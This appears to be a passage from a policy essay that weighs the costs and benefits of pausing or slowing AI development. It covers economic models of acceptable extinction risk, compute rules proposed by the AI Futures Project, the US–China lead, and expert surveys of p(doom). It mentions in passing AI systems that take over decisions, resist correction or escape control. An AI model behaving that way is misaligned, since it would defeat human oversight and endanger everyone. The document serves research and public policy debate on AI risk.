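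A thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg shows how the inference works. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. You can bet on red or blue, and a correct bet wins $10. Red has a one in three chance of winning, and blue has anything from zero to two in three. If you take the whole range seriously, the alpha rule values the bet on red at $3.33 and the bet on blue at $6.67 × (1 − α). Preferring red therefore implies that your alpha is above one half, but no fact about the urn makes that alpha correct.

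An official's alpha is much harder to infer from a decision about AI than from an experiment. An experimenter can offer many bets and knows what is in the urn, whereas a government decides whether to pause AI once or twice and has to judge the range of probabilities for itself. Experiments have measured how officials respond to uncertain odds, but people may respond differently when the stakes are larger. With the original table, a minister who thinks the chance of danger could be anything from 1% to 80% and has an alpha of 0.9 orders a pause. So does a minister who thinks it lies between 60% and 90% and has an alpha of 0.4. The first is extremely cautious, while the second gives slightly more weight to the best case but has listened to more pessimistic experts.

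## Economic models of how much catastrophic risk to accept

The losses in the preceding tables are made-up numbers. Several economists and one philosopher have tried to replace such numbers with measured quantities, such as incomes, death rates and what people pay for their own safety. They use these to calculate how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for AI's possible benefits. Their answers range from less than 1 in 50,000 to 97%, and very little of that range comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

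### The highest risk worth taking

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, reduces the problem to a single choice. With AI, consumption per person grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, but there is a one-off chance δ (delta) that AI kills everybody at the outset. Jones, a Stanford economist, imagines a planner who compares total welfare, W, with and without AI. Welfare adds up the well-being of everyone alive in each year, with later years counting somewhat less and death counting as zero. The planner adopts AI if

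(1 − δ) × W(with AI) > W(without AI)

so the highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − W(without AI) / W(with AI)

This is another break-even probability, and it depends on the size of the benefits, not on any forecast of catastrophe.

To calculate W, Jones needs a value for a year of life relative to death. American agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left. Average annual consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

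He also needs to know how much better a year of life becomes as people get richer. Economists describe this with γ (gamma), the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being has a ceiling. Suppose γ is 2 and a year of life for the average American today scores 6. Doubling consumption would raise the score to 6.5, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.

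In those units, with Jones's other assumptions, total welfare is 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, which gives a cutoff of 4.9%. Under log utility the totals are 350 and 550, and the cutoff is over a third. Jones's results for three values of γ are:

| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
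| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The cutoff falls steeply down the first column because people who already live well would gain little from more consumption and would lose a great deal by dying. For the same reason, even infinite wealth barely raises the cutoff when γ is 2 or 3.

Better health raises the cutoff a great deal. In the middle column, AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years don't have diminishing returns the way extra consumption does. Jones discounts later years by 1% a year on top of the chance of dying, so the weight of the future shrinks by 2% a year without AI and by 1.5% with it. That difference alone makes the future worth a third more, so a planner could accept a 25% chance of losing it in exchange for the improvement. The cutoffs in both lower rows are therefore slightly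 above 25%. By the same formula, cutting mortality by just a tenth would double the cutoff at a γ of 2, to almost 10%.

Jones assumes that AI would halve mortality but does not estimate how likely this is. Two people who agree on the chance of extinction could still differ sixfold on how much extinction risk to accept, because only one of them expects AI to cure heart disease.

Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the cutoff. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the infinite-consumption case, the cutoff at a γ of 3 falls from 2.6% to 0.9%, because extinction then counts as a greater loss. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

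A second version of the model shows that the forecast still matters. In this version, AI carries a risk of extinction every year it runs, and society chooses when to stop. It should continue until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that ratio is 10. Under log utility, the value of life takes 40 years to rise from 6 to 10, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction reaches 33%. With a γ of 2, the same rise takes four and a half years, and the chance of extinction is 4%. But if the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is 5. The value of life is already higher than that, so society should never start running AI, even under log utility. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and nobody today could tell a 1% yearly risk from a 2% one.

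Jones lists further reasons to treat the cutoffs as rough. Poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they would accept more risk than rich people. His model also treats the certain death of a tenth of humanity and a 1 in 10 chance that everyone dies as equally bad. Many people think the second is worse, and a model that reflected their view would give a lower cutoff.

### Why another model arrives at 0.28%

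Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question and reach a far stricter answer. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity or permanently disempowers it. They split it into four steps. AI must become able to do all human work and then take over the main decisions. After that, either its goals conflict with human welfare, or they start out sound but it later resists correction. Giving each step a 1 in 2 chance yields a p(doom) of 19%. Because experts' estimates run from near zero to near certainty, Growiec and Prettner calculate how much risk a planner should tolerate instead of choosing one estimate.

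In their baseline, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and the coefficient of risk aversion is 1.5. The planner accepts a one-off risk of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%, even though the faster growth and milder risk aversion should both make this planner accept more risk than Jones's. With a coefficient of 2, the limit falls to about 1 in 87,000. Under log utility it is 45%, higher than Jones's figure.

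The cutoffs for acceptable risk differ mainly because the models value a year of life differently. Jones sets it at six years of consumption, to match what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the bare minimum for survival, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. On that scale, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. At $40,000 a year, that is $17 million, more than American agencies assign to a whole life. In their model, people already enjoy 99.5% of the well-being that any amount of money could bring, so even explosive growth would add almost nothing to it. Replacing the 430 with Jones's 6, with everything else unchanged, raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%.

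The usual value of life is estimated from small personal risks, so a planner could defend using a much higher one for extinction. But the 0.28% depends on a value that nobody has observed, and quoting it as the result of "realistic" risk aversion leaves out the assumption that affects it most. Growiec and Prettner themselves call applying this kind of utility function to extinction "uncharted territory". They also leave longer lives out of their main calculations, arguing that AI might raise other extinction risks as easily as lower them. That is a fair point about pandemics and nuclear war, but it doesn't address cures for ordinary diseases.

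They also consider delayed disasters, in addition to the one-off risk that Jones models. The baseline planner would adopt AI even if it were certain to cause extinction, provided that extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover, because discounting makes such a distant loss very small. If the danger instead keeps growing with consumption and nobody acts to contain it, the planner never adopts AI.

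### Counting the deaths during a delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches the opposite extreme by counting only people alive now. Stuart Russell compares the race for superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths.

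His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, with probability x, everybody dies at once. Launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%.

The 97% is a break-even point for average lifespan, and it is very sensitive to the assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, of the same quality as now, the break-even risk would be a third. If the 1,400 years stayed but the future were discounted at 3% a year, it would be about 44%, because the later centuries would hardly count.

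Bostrom also asks when to launch, given that safety research may reduce the risk in the meantime. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of success grows at a faster rate than people die. With a constant death rate and 40 years left on average, 1 person in 40 dies each year, so the chance of success must grow by about 2.5% a year in relative terms. Suppose the risk is 20%. If a year of research cuts it to 17%, the chance of success rises from 80% to 83%, a relative gain of nearly 4%, and waiting is worthwhile. If research only cuts the risk to 19%, the relative gain is 1.25%, and waiting isn't worthwhile.

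The result in that example depends on the death rate. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people alive today are not yet old. At that rate, even the smaller safety gain would justify a year's wait. The actual death rate is the better guide for a delay of a few years, so assuming a constant rate overstates the harm of short pauses.

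Even so, Bostrom finds that some delay is often best. The best delay is typically under ten years, unless the initial danger is very high and safety research is slow. But slow research can also shorten the best delay, because each year of waiting then achieves less. In many cases he favours developing the system quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

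The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. When Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, he cautioned that a full judgement would have to include important factors he had left out. One reader there expected people to cite it in favour of acceleration anyway, and thought the calculation had "close to zero relevance for policy". Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the paper's standpoint on its own, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view.

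A count of life-years omits things people want, such as good lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Accepting the risk of AI also differs from accepting risky surgery, because a surgeon needs the consent of one patient, while AI would affect eight billion people who disagree. Still, if AI would lead to life-saving medicine, delaying it would mean deaths that the medicine could have prevented, and an analysis of a long pause is incomplete if it leaves them out.

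### Spending to reduce the risk

In a later paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. Jones starts from the official value of a statistical life, $10 million, which makes removing a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year of GDP per person in the United States, which is about $85,000. If the danger could come at any time in the next two decades, people could spread the payment over 20 years at $5,000 each a year, a little over 5% of GDP.

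Jones compares this with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and many experts put the danger from AI at least that high. The comparison shows that a society will accept a cost of this size, but Jones admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. He and two colleagues had earlier used standard values of life to calculate that avoiding a disease with 0.44% mortality would be worth 28% of GDP. Either Americans gave up far too little, or they value their safety less than the standard figures imply, or giving up more would have added little protection.

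Jones models how much to spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. In his baseline, the chance of extinction is 1% over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If each dollar were a fifth as effective, the best amount would be zero, because even the first dollar would do more good elsewhere.

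Nobody knows how effective the spending would be, so he ran 10 million simulations with the unknowns drawn at random from wide ranges, including an extinction risk between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. These figures leave out the welfare of future generations, and giving it even modest weight raises the average to 18.4%.

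The result that most scenarios justify spending 1% of GDP therefore depends on treating every level of effectiveness in the range as equally likely, which is the principle of insufficient reason again, applied to safety research. One per cent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, whereas Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about $50 million went to reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. The first few billion dollars of extra spending might do a lot of good, but that would be little evidence about the effect of the two-hundredth billion.

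The forecast affects optimal spending far more than it affects the acceptable risk. Lowering the baseline chance of extinction from 1% to 0.1% cuts optimal spending from 15.8% of GDP to zero. Raising the top of the range for that chance from 2% to 10% increases average optimal spending across simulations to 20.7% of GDP.

Growiec and Prettner produce larger figures because they estimate the value of removing the danger completely, by whatever means. Even under log utility, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less drastic than it sounds because income grows by 30% a year in the model, so consumption would return to today's level within about seven years.

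Even for a low estimate of the danger, they find a willingness to pay at least 10% of consumption a year. They link this case to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who puts the probability of doom below 0.01%. But the calculation assumes that AI has taken over, then applies a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later. In their own illustration of LeCun's view, a takeover has only a 1 in 200 chance. The 10% is therefore the price of removing a danger of about 2%, about 200 times his estimate.

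### Spending is not restricting

An argument for spending 1% of GDP on safety research does not justify a pause that costs 1% of GDP, because funding research lets developers continue their work, while a restriction such as a pause delays whatever AI would have brought.

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends Jones's first model to allow for pauses during which safety improves. A correction in August 2025 reported that the original code had sometimes missed the best answer, and that under some assumptions a pause is optimal after all.

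Two other models consider when to adopt a technology while people are still learning about its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman, as Jones summarises them, show that delaying a transformative technology can be optimal if its harms are irreversible. In a 2024 paper on the optimal rate of AI adoption, Joshua Gans points out that faster adoption can be better if people learn about harms mainly by using AI, because it reveals the harms sooner. This is the choice described earlier between waiting and taking a small step.

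The value of a statistical life offers a rough way to judge whether a pause is worthwhile. At $10 million a life, a one-year pause that costs 1% of GDP, or $850 a person, is worth the money if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least about 1 in 12,000. If AI would have halved the death rate during that year, as in Jones's optimistic case, then 1 person in 200 dies because of the pause, and it must lower the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 200 to save more lives than are lost. None of these models includes an estimate of how much a year's pause would lower the risk.

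## Cost estimates for specific limits on AI development

The cost of restricting AI development depends heavily on the restriction. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* roughly estimates that testing a new model for dangerous abilities would cost perhaps $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more it projected for training GPT-6. But testing alone leaves developers free to continue, and rules that would slow them down cost more.

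### Four ways to slow down

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, sets out four rules that the US government could impose on American companies. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and it wrote the AI 2027 scenario.

A temporary pause would stop companies from improving their best models, including those they use only internally. The government could require them to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. A regulator would then only need to check that no chips are being used to train or improve models. The group regards this as a stopgap. Companies might stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models.

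Minimum compute shares would reserve, for example, 70% of a company's compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Auditors inside the company would have to see how the compute is used, but they would struggle to tell safety research from capability research because most projects involve some of both. The group proposes making companies publish almost everything they do with the safety share. A company could still use that share to improve its models, but it would bear the whole cost while its competitors also got the results. However, a company might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid leaking them.

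Under a lag on research models, companies could not use a model for AI research until, say, nine months after its training ended. Auditors would need to see what each model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research.

A risk ceiling would limit each company to, for example, a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe per month. Nobody can measure that risk directly, so independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate it, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be the best rule if done well, because it rewards anything that lowers the risk, such as withdrawing a model that has misbehaved. However, it expects companies to pressure the assessors and warns that a malicious government could use the assessments to punish a company it dislikes.

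A 1% ceiling is lenient. If three companies each ran that risk every month for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 60%. The group itself notes that American aviation rules allow at most a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

### How slowing down changes the danger

The economist Gan built a model to compare these rules. In it, a company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%, and total compute doubles every six months. The model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task.

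Running an AI model is dangerous for as long as the model is in use. Moving to a stronger model is also dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties, but this second danger depends on how much ability the company adds, not on how long it takes. Gan compares the two dangers to those of climbing a mountain, where cold and thin air threaten a climber for every day spent near the summit, while the risk of a fall depends on the distance climbed.

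Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both dangers in the same proportion:

monthly danger = (danger of running + danger per step × speed) × e^(−S)

Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger, for the current model and for every later one.

Slowing down usually makes things worse unless people learn something in the meantime, because the company still takes every step and spends longer with dangerous models. If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum compute shares raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points in Gan's scenario, and the lag on research models raises it by 17 points.

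An early pause is an exception, because stopping for a year at the outset lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points even if the research is useless. The company waits while its models are still fairly safe, and because its compute keeps growing, it then gets through the dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that a hurried step is no more dangerous than a slow one. The AI Futures Project worries about such a rush at the end of an international pause that has left a lot of compute unused.

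The next table shows how far each rule lowers the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points, from a starting level of 75%. Gan adjusts each rule so that it delays development by up to a year. A minus sign means the chance rises.

| Rule | Main scenario | Safety research a quarter as productive | Safety research three times as productive by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, all compute to customers | 12 | 6 | 13 |
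| Pause, research compute to safety | 55 | 21 | 55 |
| Minimum compute shares | 59 | 15 | 63 |
| Lag on research models | 7 | −12 | 19 |
| Risk ceiling | 11 | −25 | 65 |

How companies use the compute freed by a pause affects the risk more than the pause itself does. In the main scenario, a pause lowers the risk more than four times as much if companies move the freed compute to safety research as it does if they use it all to serve customers. Moving compute from customers to safety research, without changing capability research, lowers the risk by 29 points and causes no delay.

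The risk ceiling does poorly in the main scenario, although the AI Futures Project prefers it. At full speed, the danger doesn't pass the ceiling until month 14 of 18, so the company slows down when its models are already dangerous and then keeps them running for longer. The group wants companies to slow down late because they will then have smarter AI to help with safety research. If stronger AI triples the productivity of that research, the ceiling does slightly better than the minimum shares, so the choice between the two rules depends largely on whether it does. Gan's simulated company also always meets the ceiling by slowing down and moving research compute to safety, and a real company might find a better way.

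### A ceiling and a deadline together

A government that fears both an AI catastrophe and competition from China would like to promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. Gan sets the ceiling at 4.9% a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies.

Without any safety research, the danger of running the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, with all compute going to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the 18 months that development takes at full speed plus 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as assumed, no rule could both keep the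 danger within the ceiling and meet the deadline.

Reaching 0.57 may not be enough, because a company that spends all its compute on safety never builds the final model. Gan describes a policy that certainly works at 0.69. The company spends all its compute on safety research for the first year, then follows its full-speed development schedule exactly a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving seven-eighths for safety. It is unknown whether any policy works between 0.57 and 0.69.

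This policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The 8% figure is based on research being only 0.69 times as productive as expected, and the 75% figure on research being fully productive. If research is fully productive in both cases, the chances are 2% and 75%.

Under the rule, customers would lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI services over five years. They would get nothing for the first 30 months, but the percentage is low because the services improve so quickly that most of the five-year value comes near the end. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, customers would wait four years and lose 43%. Gan also assumes that compute would keep doubling every six months regardless of the rule, but a company that served nobody for two and a half years would have no sales to pay for that growth.

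Better evidence would reduce the losses from the policy. A government that could rule out productivity below the assumed level would need only seven and a half months of pure safety research. Customers would keep some service throughout the later development and lose 4.1% of the five-year value, though they would lose about half of the value of the first two years. The chance of catastrophe would be 8%.

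Gan reports the lost services and the risk without converting one into the other. The value of a statistical life allows a crude conversion. If five years of AI services are worth $10 trillion to Americans, losing 13% of them costs $1.3 trillion. At $10 million for each of 340 million lives, that loss is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by at least about 1 in 2,600. Gan's policy lowers the chance of catastrophe by far more than that, so the lost services alone would hardly be reason enough to reject it, unless the true danger is thousands of times smaller than Gan estimates or a catastrophe would leave most people alive.

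### One group's numbers

Gan took five inputs from the AI Futures Project: 18 months of development at full speed, a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, a 40% chance with a risk ceiling, three leading companies, and a year for China to catch up. The group said it was "highly uncertain" about the speed of development and the difficulty of making AI safe, and it gave the 75% and the 40% only "for the sake of example".

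Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so Gan chose the rate at which a year's pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which is 8.3% of all later danger per month. The estimates of the danger and of the benefit of delay therefore both come from one example by one group of forecasters.

Other forecasters give much lower chances of catastrophe, and Gan reran the scenario at 25%, 10% and 5%. The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 stayed the same, but Gan also tightened the ceiling in proportion, from 4.9% a month to 0.18% in the 5% case. If the government kept the original ceiling and the true risk were 5%, development at full speed would stay just below the ceiling, so it would not restrict anyone.

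The policy also achieves less for the same sacrifice if the starting risk is lower. If that risk were 5% and the policy cut it by the same proportion, customers would still give up 13% of their services, but the chance of catastrophe would fall to roughly 0.3%, a drop of less than 5 percentage points instead of 67.

If development takes 36 months, the thresholds fall only slightly, to 0.50 and 0.59. They depend much more on whether early research still applies to later models. If half of what researchers learn no longer applies by the end, the policy of learning first requires research to be 1.07 times as productive as Gan assumes, and a government could no longer rely on it.

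### The lead over China

Gan's deadline represents the objection that opponents of a slowdown raise most often, that America would lose its lead. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months. It thinks China would take longer to catch up, about a year, if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies would have no new American models to learn from. If the United States could delay by only six months, keeping both promises would require safety research to be at least 0.72 times (17.2/24) as productive as Gan assumes.

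In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published an analysis of how Chinese companies would respond to an American slowdown. It estimated that China was six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. The smaller estimate relies mainly on measurements by the research group Epoch AI, which dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk added that the true lead may be about two months longer, because American companies often hold back their best models.

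The larger figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. It estimates that the top American companies have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk thinks being behind helps them somewhat more than this, because a company a few months behind can also buy the same training data later at a much lower price, read about methods others have already proven, and benefit from stolen secrets.

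Limits on compute would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, according to ChinaTalk, because each step in ability takes several times more compute than the last. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that a 16-fold advantage, or four doublings, gives a lead of roughly three months per doubling. American companies that lost half their compute would therefore fall back by about three months. Relative to Gan's full-speed shares, the AI Futures Project's minimum shares would cut the compute that effectively goes to capability research by about four-fifths, even counting what companies learn from published safety research. The American advantage would then shrink to about threefold, a lead of five or six months, which would leave much less room for error.

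Delaying releases might not shrink America's lead over China, because Chinese companies learn from released American models. If that learning saves them six months, and American companies hold every model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose six months of new models to learn from and the gap may hardly change. The argument depends on how much they still learn this way. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, release delays would slow Chinese companies less. ChinaTalk doubts it will last, particularly for programming, where a model's actions remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden. Programming is also where Chinese companies are closest to American ones, and it is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

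Other evidence is less favorable to a slowdown. In *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast episode from the newsletter ChinaTalk, one of its contributors said that the United States had been pulling further ahead until the Chinese model Kimi K3 left everyone in American AI "a little bit afraid". The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cites Alibaba's announcement of more than $53 billion for a plan to reach superintelligence. A budget that large shows that a rival intends to continue, but it doesn't measure how many months the rival would gain from a US pause.

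### When a state would choose to pause

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) question the assumption that a state always does better by racing. They model two states that each either race to superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and between 0 and 1 if its rival does, and both lose C if the winner's system escapes control. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe.

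Take two evenly matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible and think the loser gets nothing. The formulas then give two thresholds for C:

- Below 1.6, both race, whatever the other does.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust.
- Above 8.9, both pause, whatever the other does.

An unequal race can end differently. If one state has an 80% chance of winning and C is 3, that state pauses and the other one races because it sees a chance to overtake.

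By this reasoning, a government that considered losing control of AI ten times as bad as winning is good would pause even if China did not. President Trump's refusal to do so suggests that he sees a smaller loss or a smaller risk, or does not reason this way at all. Roussel and colleagues also used judgement in setting the risk of loss of control and similar disasters at 15%, after looking at surveys in which the median forecast for extinction was about 5%. At a 5% risk, C would have to reach 2.9 instead of 1.6 before the two evenly matched states would agree to a joint pause.

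The model also leaves out the main cost of pausing, which is delay. If both states pause, one of them still wins the full prize, and the prize loses no value by arriving years later. Roussel and colleagues therefore show that the fear of losing to a rival need not rule out a pause, but not that a pause is worth the delay.

### Stopping training while existing models keep running

International agreements could provide much more time than the year or so that the United States has alone. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the release of *AI 2040* on 9 July. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers", and that people have to avoid the risks to benefit from the growth.

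The cost of such a pause depends on how well governments can stop the training of new models without shutting down existing ones. The AI Futures Project thinks that if governments had to act without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, and customers would lose the services that run on them. Plan A would instead modify data centres so that their chips can run existing models but cannot train new ones. Companies could then keep selling AI services throughout the pause.

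In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) write that the first hardware for checking that both countries comply with Plan A would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. About 99% of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. These estimates come from people who want the plan to go ahead, and they cover only the checking. Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, and its authors give something like the plan a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

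### Costs without a figure

Neither Gan nor Roussel and colleagues estimate how much revenue AI companies would lose, how much slower the economy would grow, or how many people would die waiting for treatments that AI might have found. The AI Futures Project's proposals for the United States do not either. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose customers but doubts that all of them would go to Chinese companies. Gan's percentages measure the value of services to customers, not profits or wages. None of these sources puts a monetary value on the power a government would gain by deciding which companies may train models, which is what critics of the Sanders bill fear most.

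*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay in favour of being able to slow AI down, concedes that the trade-offs could weigh against the restrictions actually available.

How much a pause would harm health depends on how many of AI's medical benefits require the models it would forbid. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, AI frozen at its present level would still transform society over 20 years as much as the internet did. If that includes medicine, a pause would delay fewer cures than Bostrom's count of 170,000 deaths a day suggests. If the important cures need superintelligence, a ten-year delay could result in hundreds of millions of additional deaths.

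## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments as sources of risk estimates

A break-even probability helps a government only if officials can roughly estimate whether the actual risk is above or below it. For AI, that estimate usually comes from an expert survey or a forecasting tournament. The figure officials see depends on whom the organisers asked, how they worded the question and how they summarised hundreds of answers in one number.

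### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed paper of 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey round, which invited people who had published in six leading venues in 2022. About 15% (2,778 people) took part, and most of them answered one of three versions of a question about extinction.

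| What AI Impacts asked in 2023 | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

All three versions include disempowerment, so a respondent could be thinking of a future where people are alive but permanently powerless. Multiplying these percentages by eight billion deaths would therefore overstate what the researchers predicted.

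The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first version ran from 0% to 70%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says that headlines in January 2024 mostly gave the median, a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Headlines using the mean from the same data would have given 16%.

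In the second row of the table, researchers asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher answers than those asked about extinction from AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, but chance is an unlikely explanation with groups this large. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

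Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers worded the question. The estimates were much lower when participants first saw the odds of some other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but nobody has shown how much less.

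AI Impacts conducted the newest round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that 19,874 invitations brought 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the first version of the question, the mean was 18.3% and the median had doubled to 10%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. These answers predate nearly all the systems people were arguing about in 2026. The sample also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts draws on.

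Nine out of ten people did not reply, so the result could be far too high if worried researchers were more likely to answer. If those who did not reply would have given an average of 2%, the true mean would be 3.6%, a fifth of the published figure. There is no evidence that the gap is that large, and Grace and colleagues note that response rates of around 10% are normal for surveys of this size. In an extreme case of self-selection, the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend and partly to an added note that AI development would continue "unimpeded".

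That added note matters for policy because p, in the three-policy example from the section on decision theory, is the chance that AI causes a disaster if nobody restricts it. AI Impacts didn't tell respondents whether to assume restrictions, so a respondent who expects governments to restrict AI will give a lower number than one who expects them to do nothing, even if the two agree about the technology.

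We also can't infer from a high estimate which policy a researcher wants. In the 2024 round, 34% said that faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% said slower progress would, and 29% preferred the current speed. Since 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome, quite a few of them apparently don't want to slow down. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering an open-ended question.

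### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

AI researchers know about AI, but they have no special skill at forecasting. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought AI experts together with superforecasters, people who have unusually good records at predicting events such as elections and wars. Over several months, they estimated the chance of human extinction from various causes and tried to persuade one another. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind, although they don't think governments should use its results. They give these estimates of extinction from AI by 2100:

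| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

In the tournament, the experts' median risk estimate is about eight times the superforecasters'. It is lower than the AI Impacts medians, but the tournament's question had a deadline and did not include disempowerment.

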